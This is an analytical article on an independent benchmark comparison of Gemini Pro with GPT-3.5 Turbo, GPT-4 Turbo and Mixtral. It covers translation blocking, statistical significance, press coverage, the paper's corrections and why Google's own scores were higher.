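2. The scores for the eight mostly unblocked languages add up to 8 × 53.31 = 426.5.
3. That leaves 7.1 points for the other 12 languages, or about 0.6 each.

The low average therefore gives almost no information about how well Gemini Pro translated into those 12 languages, because the model produced hardly any translations. A score near zero still accurately described the product for someone who needed Hausa or Igbo.

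The pattern of blocking matches Google's list of supported languages. Banks and Gokturk had said at the launch that Gemini Pro supported 38 languages, and a May 2024 copy of Google's *Available languages* lists 38. None of the 12 mostly blocked languages is among them. Of the other eight, only Magahi, spoken in India, and Limburgish, spoken in and around the Dutch province of Limburg, are missing. In *When will additional languages be available in Gemini?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an app developer described the same behavior. Spanish and English worked, but Galician, Basque and Catalan produced errors. React Native Firebase's documentation for a later version of the interface includes a separate stop reason for unsupported languages. The blocking was thus very probably a decision about which languages to offer rather than a reaction to the content of the sentences.

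On the eight mostly unblocked languages, Gemini Pro beat both GPT models on five. The paper's summary says that it outperformed both, and the repository speaks of a "superior ability to translate into other languages". But GPT-4 Turbo's average over the eight was 54.00, slightly higher than Gemini Pro's. Splitting the eight by Google's list explains how both can be true. (The paper does not make this split. The averages for the two unsupported languages follow from the other two rows.)

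| Languages | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on Google's list | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| Magahi and Limburgish | about 37 | about 46 |
| All 8 | 53.31 | 54.00 |

Gemini Pro led by about two points on the six tested languages that Google supported, where GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0. It trailed GPT-4 Turbo by more than eight points on the two unsupported languages, which reversed the overall order. Some of the deficit may come from blocking, since a language counts as mostly unblocked even if a sizable minority of its requests failed. The paper's summary is too broad, and an accurate one would say that Gemini Pro translated better on average than either GPT model into the six supported languages.

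The translation scores in the repository differ slightly from those in the revised paper. In the repository, Gemini Pro scores 56.14 and GPT-4 Turbo 57.15 on the unblocked languages, and 22.83 and 51.63 on all 20. The models rank in the same order in both sets, but a quoted score is ambiguous unless its source is named.

### Could the small gaps be luck?

Several of the gaps between Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo are only one or two points. The simple standard error from the invented example of short and long questions gives a rough idea of which gaps could be due to chance. This check is not part of the paper, and it treats the two models' scores as independent even though both models answered the same questions.

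For five-shot MMLU, the standard error of the gap is √((0.652 × 0.348 + 0.678 × 0.322)/14,042) = 0.0056, or 0.56 points, so the gap of 2.5 points is about 4.5 standard errors. By convention, a gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Dataset | Questions | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five-shot | 14,042 | 2.5 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
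| HumanEval | 164 | 14.6 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| MAWPS | 600 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| WebArena | 812 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The gaps on GSM8K and MMLU differ by less than a point, but only the MMLU gap is convincing, because MMLU has more than ten times as many questions. HumanEval has very few questions, but its gap is so large that it is also unlikely to be due to luck.

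Pairing the two models' scores question by question would usually make the standard errors smaller. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the fluctuation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method and gives a formula for the reduction. If the two models' scores on GSM8K had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 1.6 to about 1.2 points, and the gap would still be only 1.4 standard errors. The correlation would have to be above 0.75 for the gap to reach two standard errors. Anyone can compute the actual correlation, because the team published every model's answers.

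Other sources of error work in the opposite direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and the MMLU gap would be only 1.8 to 2.7 standard errors.

Gemini Pro came second on all nine English datasets, which is better evidence of a difference between the two models than most of the individual gaps. If the models were equally good on every dataset, the probability of this result would be about (1/2)<sup>9</sup>, or 0.2%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the whole pattern, but a prompt format or scoring rule could have favored OpenAI's models throughout.

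## How the Gemini report was received and corrected

Neubig's team posted the first version of the Gemini comparison on the evening of Monday 18 December 2023 and replaced it around midday on Sunday 24 December. Most of the press coverage appeared between those dates, so it relied on scores that the team later changed.

### The press and Google's reply

VentureBeat, a technology news site, covered the paper on 19 December and later added Google's response. AIPressRoom's *Google Gemini is not even as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2023) reposts that article. VentureBeat asked whether Google would ever get an AI release right on the first try, and reminded readers that Google had staged parts of its Gemini launch video. The headline was harsher than the paper, which called Gemini Pro's accuracy "comparable but slightly inferior" to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School,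 stayed closer to that wording when he posted that the paper confirmed Gemini Pro was the equivalent of the free ChatGPT.

VentureBeat found one result in Google's favor. According to the first version of the paper, Gemini Pro beat Mixtral on every task, and the article concluded that Google was still ahead of the best open models. Five days later, the team dropped its claim about Mixtral.

The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* compared the team's scores with Google's and called the differences significant and unexplained. It argued that AI companies' own benchmark results are not a reliable measure and that the field needs neutral testing. By 21 December, newsletters had also covered the story. *Gemini gets schooled by... GPT 3.5?* (Cheung, 2023) said that Gemini had received "a lump of coal".

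Google's spokesperson referred VentureBeat to the table in the launch report and repeated that Gemini Pro outperformed GPT-3.5. The reply did not address any of the team's results. Much of it was a quotation from the launch report about contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. In the quoted passage, Google described giving Gemini Pro about a hundred extra training steps on web text related to HellaSwag, the test of plausible next steps. The model's score rose to 89.6%, compared with 84.7% in Google's main table, although Google used different numbers of solved examples for the two figures. The passage gives good reason to distrust benchmark scores in general, but it doesn't explain why two groups got different scores for the same model on the same test.

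Google's spokesperson could have stressed better evidence. For its launch report, Google wrote a new set of Python problems, Natural2Code, and kept it off the web. Gemini Pro solved 69.6% of them, while GPT-3.5, which Google ran itself in November 2023, solved 62.3%. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain Gemini Pro's lead. But outsiders could not repeat the test because Google kept the problems private.

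### What the team corrected

The team went on querying the models until 22 December. The revised version differs from the first in three main ways.

By default, safety filters in Google's programming interface blocked some requests on sensitive subjects, and the first version of the report counted each blocked request as a wrong answer. With the filters on, Gemini Pro answered more than 95% of the questions in most MMLU subjects, but only 85% of those on moral scenarios and 28% of those on human sexuality, so its score on human sexuality could not have exceeded 28%. For the revised version, the team switched the filters off and described their effect separately. The new scores are a better measure of the model's ability, although a developer who kept Google's default settings would have got results closer to the original scores.

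The Gemini team, which had seen an earlier draft, recommended prompts and helped Neubig's team try to reproduce Google's scores. Neubig's team adopted a recommended prompt only if it gave better results for every family of models. This rule excluded prompts that helped only Gemini, so Gemini Pro may not have been tested with the prompts that suited it best.

Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, pointed out on social media that the team had tested a third-party version of Mixtral. Mistral had first released the model as a download without documentation, which made the mix-up easier. The team switched to Mistral's official instruction-following version. Other readers corrected the paper's description of how Mixtral works. The model has eight groups of parameters in each feedforward block and uses two of them for each token. VentureBeat had described it, also wrongly, as several smaller models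 chained together.

The team also changed the temperature for the code tasks to 0, a setting that makes a model always choose the most probable next token. This had worked best for all the models.

| Model | Test | First version | Revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | MMLU, five-shot | 64.12 | 65.22 | +1.10 |
| Gemini Pro | MMLU, chain of thought | 60.63 | 62.09 | +1.46 |
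| Gemini Pro | BIG-Bench-Hard | 65.6 | 67.53 | +1.9 |
| Gemini Pro | GSM8K | 69.67 | 76.42 | +6.75 |
| Mixtral | BIG-Bench-Hard | 41.76 | 60.76 | +19.00 |
| Mixtral | GSM8K | 58.45 | 71.65 | +13.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU, five-shot | 67.75 | 67.75 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU, chain of thought | 70.07 | 70.07 | 0 |

In the last two rows, both GPT models have exactly the same MMLU scores in the two versions, so the team almost certainly left the MMLU prompts and scoring rules alone. Gemini Pro's gain on MMLU must then come from something that affected only Gemini, and the filters are the most likely cause. If Gemini Pro would have got about 65% of the blocked questions right, a gain of 1.10 points corresponds to about 1.7% of the questions (1.10/0.65), or roughly 240 out of 14,042. That is plausible given the response rates.

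The larger gain on GSM8K probably has a different cause, because few grade-school math problems would trigger a safety filter. The most likely explanation is new prompts. If so, changing the prompts raised Gemini Pro's score by about four times the final 1.6-point gap between it and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Which conclusions changed

Gemini Pro still trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo on every English dataset, so the main finding was unchanged. The claim about Mixtral no longer held, because the official Mixtral beat Gemini Pro on five-shot MMLU, SVAMP and ODEX. Only its 3.6-point lead on MMLU is convincing, since it led by just half a point on SVAMP and three problems out of 439 on ODEX. Gemini Pro remained well ahead on HumanEval and BIG-Bench-Hard, so the revised scores don't show that Mixtral is the better model overall.

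Human ratings placed the models in a slightly different order. The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM, says Mistral* (2023) reported that Mixtral was just ahead of both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro on the leaderboard of LMSys, the group behind Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena users judged whole answers to their own questions, so both results can be right.

The revised version was more modest in its praise of Gemini Pro's translation. In the first version, Gemini Pro beat both GPT models on eight of the 20 languages and every other system on four, but these counts fell to five and three in the revision. Switching off the safety filters did not end the heavy blocking in some languages. The first version had reported it in about ten languages, and the revised version counted 12. This supports the explanation that Google had limited the languages on offer, since disabling a filter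 for sensitive content should have ended the blocking.

The findings about particular MMLU subjects changed the most. The table lists the subjects that the team singled out in each version.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro furthest behind GPT-3.5 Turbo | human sexuality, formal logic, elementary mathematics, professional medicine | human sexuality, marketing, abstract algebra, miscellaneous |
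| Gemini Pro ahead | security studies, high school microeconomics | security studies, high school macroeconomics, high school biology, college biology |

Only human sexuality and security studies appear in both columns. The filters may explain why professional medicine dropped off the list, but they can hardly explain why formal logic did. MMLU has 57 subjects with an average of about 246 questions each. For a subject of that size, the standard error of the gap between the models is about four points. Even if the true gap were the same in every subject, the measured gap would differ from it by more than two standard errors in about three of the 57. A list of the most extreme subjects will therefore include some that are there by chance, and a small change in the test can replace them. The Decoder had attributed the results on formal logic and elementary mathematics to a weakness in basic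 mathematical reasoning, but results from those two subjects could not support that conclusion.

### Why Google's scores were higher

Google's own scores for Gemini Pro remained higher than the team's even after the corrections.

| Test | Google | Revised version | Gap | Known difference in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five-shot | 71.8 | 65.2 | 6.6 | none |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 79.1 | 62.1 | 17.0 | Google used eight attempts |
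| BIG-Bench-Hard | 75.0 | 67.5 | 7.5 | none |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 76.4 | 10.1 | Google used a vote over 32 attempts |
| HumanEval | 67.7 | 59.8 | 7.9 | none |

Repeated sampling explains part of the two largest gaps. If a model solves a math problem in 60% of its attempts, the correct answer will have an outright majority in a batch of 32 attempts more than 80% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps less when the model keeps making the same mistake.

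On MMLU, the software used the most common answer from Gemini Pro's eight attempts only if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using other questions. This fallback can raise the score more than the repeated attempts do. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% when it answered without reasoning, 85.0% with 32 chains of reasoning and no fallback, and 90.0% with the full procedure.

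The 17-point gap on MMLU with reasoning has three parts. Google's procedure raised Gemini Pro's score 7.3 points above Google's own five-shot result. Another 6.6 points are the difference between Google's five-shot result and that of Neubig's team. The remaining 3.1 points arose because Gemini Pro did worse in the team's test with a single chain of reasoning than with a direct answer. The team had decided against repeated sampling because it costs much more and many users could not afford it.

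A gap of 6.6 points remains on MMLU, where both groups used five examples and one answer. The filters don't explain any of it, because the team had already switched them off. In the revised version, neulab attributes the gap to prompt sensitivity. That may be right, but nobody could test it without Google's exact prompts and outputs.

The disagreement on BIG-Bench-Hard is harder to dismiss because both models' scores differ between the two tests. Google measured GPT-3.5 itself in November 2023 and got 66.6%, while Neubig's team got 71.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo a month later. Gemini Pro scored 8.4 points higher than GPT-3.5 in Google's test and 3.5 points lower in the team's, though both groups put three solved examples in the prompt. A scoring rule could explain part of this. The standard software searches for the phrase "So the answer is" and misses correct answers that are worded differently.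 The team found that some models didn't use the phrase, so for multiple-choice questions it took the last word of the output instead. If Google used the stricter rule, GPT-3.5 may have lost points in its test, but that would not explain why Gemini Pro scored higher there than in the team's.

On HumanEval, the difference of 7.9 points is 13 of the 164 problems. The team wrote in a footnote that it suspected the prompts were the cause and would keep investigating. Its scoring may also have been stricter, because it ran the function from each reply without adding missing library imports. A correct function would fail if the reply left out a needed import. The team's published outputs would show how often this happened to Gemini Pro.

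### Whether the rerun proved anything

Klu, an AI software company, objected that the team had simply rerun existing benchmarks and that its scores were lower than the developers' official ones "in all instances". The claim about scores is wrong, although the higher scores came from newer versions of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored far higher on GSM8K and HumanEval than the GPT-3.5 figures in Google's table, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 76.8% on HumanEval, against the 67.0% that OpenAI had reported for the original GPT-4.

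A poor prompt seriously distorts a comparison only if it lowers one model's score more than another's. If it lowers every score by five points, the gaps between models stay the same. There is some evidence of an uneven effect on five-shot MMLU, where Gemini Pro scored 6.6 points lower in the team's test than in Google's table, and GPT-3.5 scored 2.3 points lower. Gemini Pro led GPT-3.5 by 1.8 points in Google's table but trailed it by 2.5 in the team's test.

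The team reran everything so that all the models would face identical conditions. The results show what a developer could expect from sending the same prompts to each model, but not which model would do best if each got its best prompt. The team lists this as a limitation and adds that the GPT models seemed less sensitive than the others to small changes in wording. The result for the math tasks, where the gaps were small, is therefore less conclusive than the result for code, where even a HumanEval score of 67.7% would have left Gemini Pro behind GPT-3.5 Turbo's 74.4%.

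The team described its work as "third-party" and "objective". It was independent of Google and OpenAI, but several of its members had a stake in the tools it used. Cabrera and Bäuerle had worked on Zeno, and another author, Krish Dholakia, came from BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM. Every query went through LiteLLM, and every analysis in the paper linked to Zeno. A widely read paper was good publicity for both products whichever model won, so the authors had a reason to publish quickly while interest in Gemini was high, but no obvious reason to favor OpenAI.

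Speed probably contributed to the errors. The team collected the data for the first version in four or five days and posted that version three days later, without noticing that it had used the wrong Mixtral model. The team corrected the mistake within a week and thanked the people who had found it.

### What happened afterwards

The team did not correct everything it had published. The revised paper's abstract limits the claim about GPT-3.5 Turbo to English tasks and no longer lists content filtering as a cause. But neulab left an outdated abstract on the public page where readers download the paper. That version says Gemini Pro was slightly inferior "on all tasks that we benchmarked" and still lists "aggressive content filtering" among the causes. The revised text also has inconsistencies. It describes Gemini Pro as worse than all the other models on MAWPS, although Mixtral scored half a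 point lower. One passage gives Gemini Pro's WebArena score as 7.09%, while the table has 7.12%.

Some other sites still carry the old claims. The Decoder's article and AIPressRoom's repost still quote the sentence about Gemini Pro beating Mixtral on every task, and neither mentions a correction. Klu's page, dated December 2025, mentions the version of 24 December but still reports that Mixtral underperformed the other models and that GPT-4 led on every benchmark. In the revised scores, Mixtral beat Gemini Pro on three of the English tests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 Turbo on ODEX.

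In 2024 Cabrera and colleagues still presented Zeno on Carnegie Mellon's website as a platform that the university's researchers built and maintained. A copy of the Hub's front page from May 2026 lists the "Gemini MMLU" and "Gemini BBH" reports, along with a translation project and a math project that Zeno attributes to two of the paper's lead authors. The paper depends on the Hub for its interactive charts, but the neulab repository also holds the models' outputs, so readers could still check individual answers if the site closed, though with more effort.

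Other groups have continued to publish outside comparisons that readers can check. For example, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) introduced a leaderboard for "transparent and reproducible evaluation" of language models in Arabic. Stanford's researchers built it with the company Arabic.AI, using established tests.
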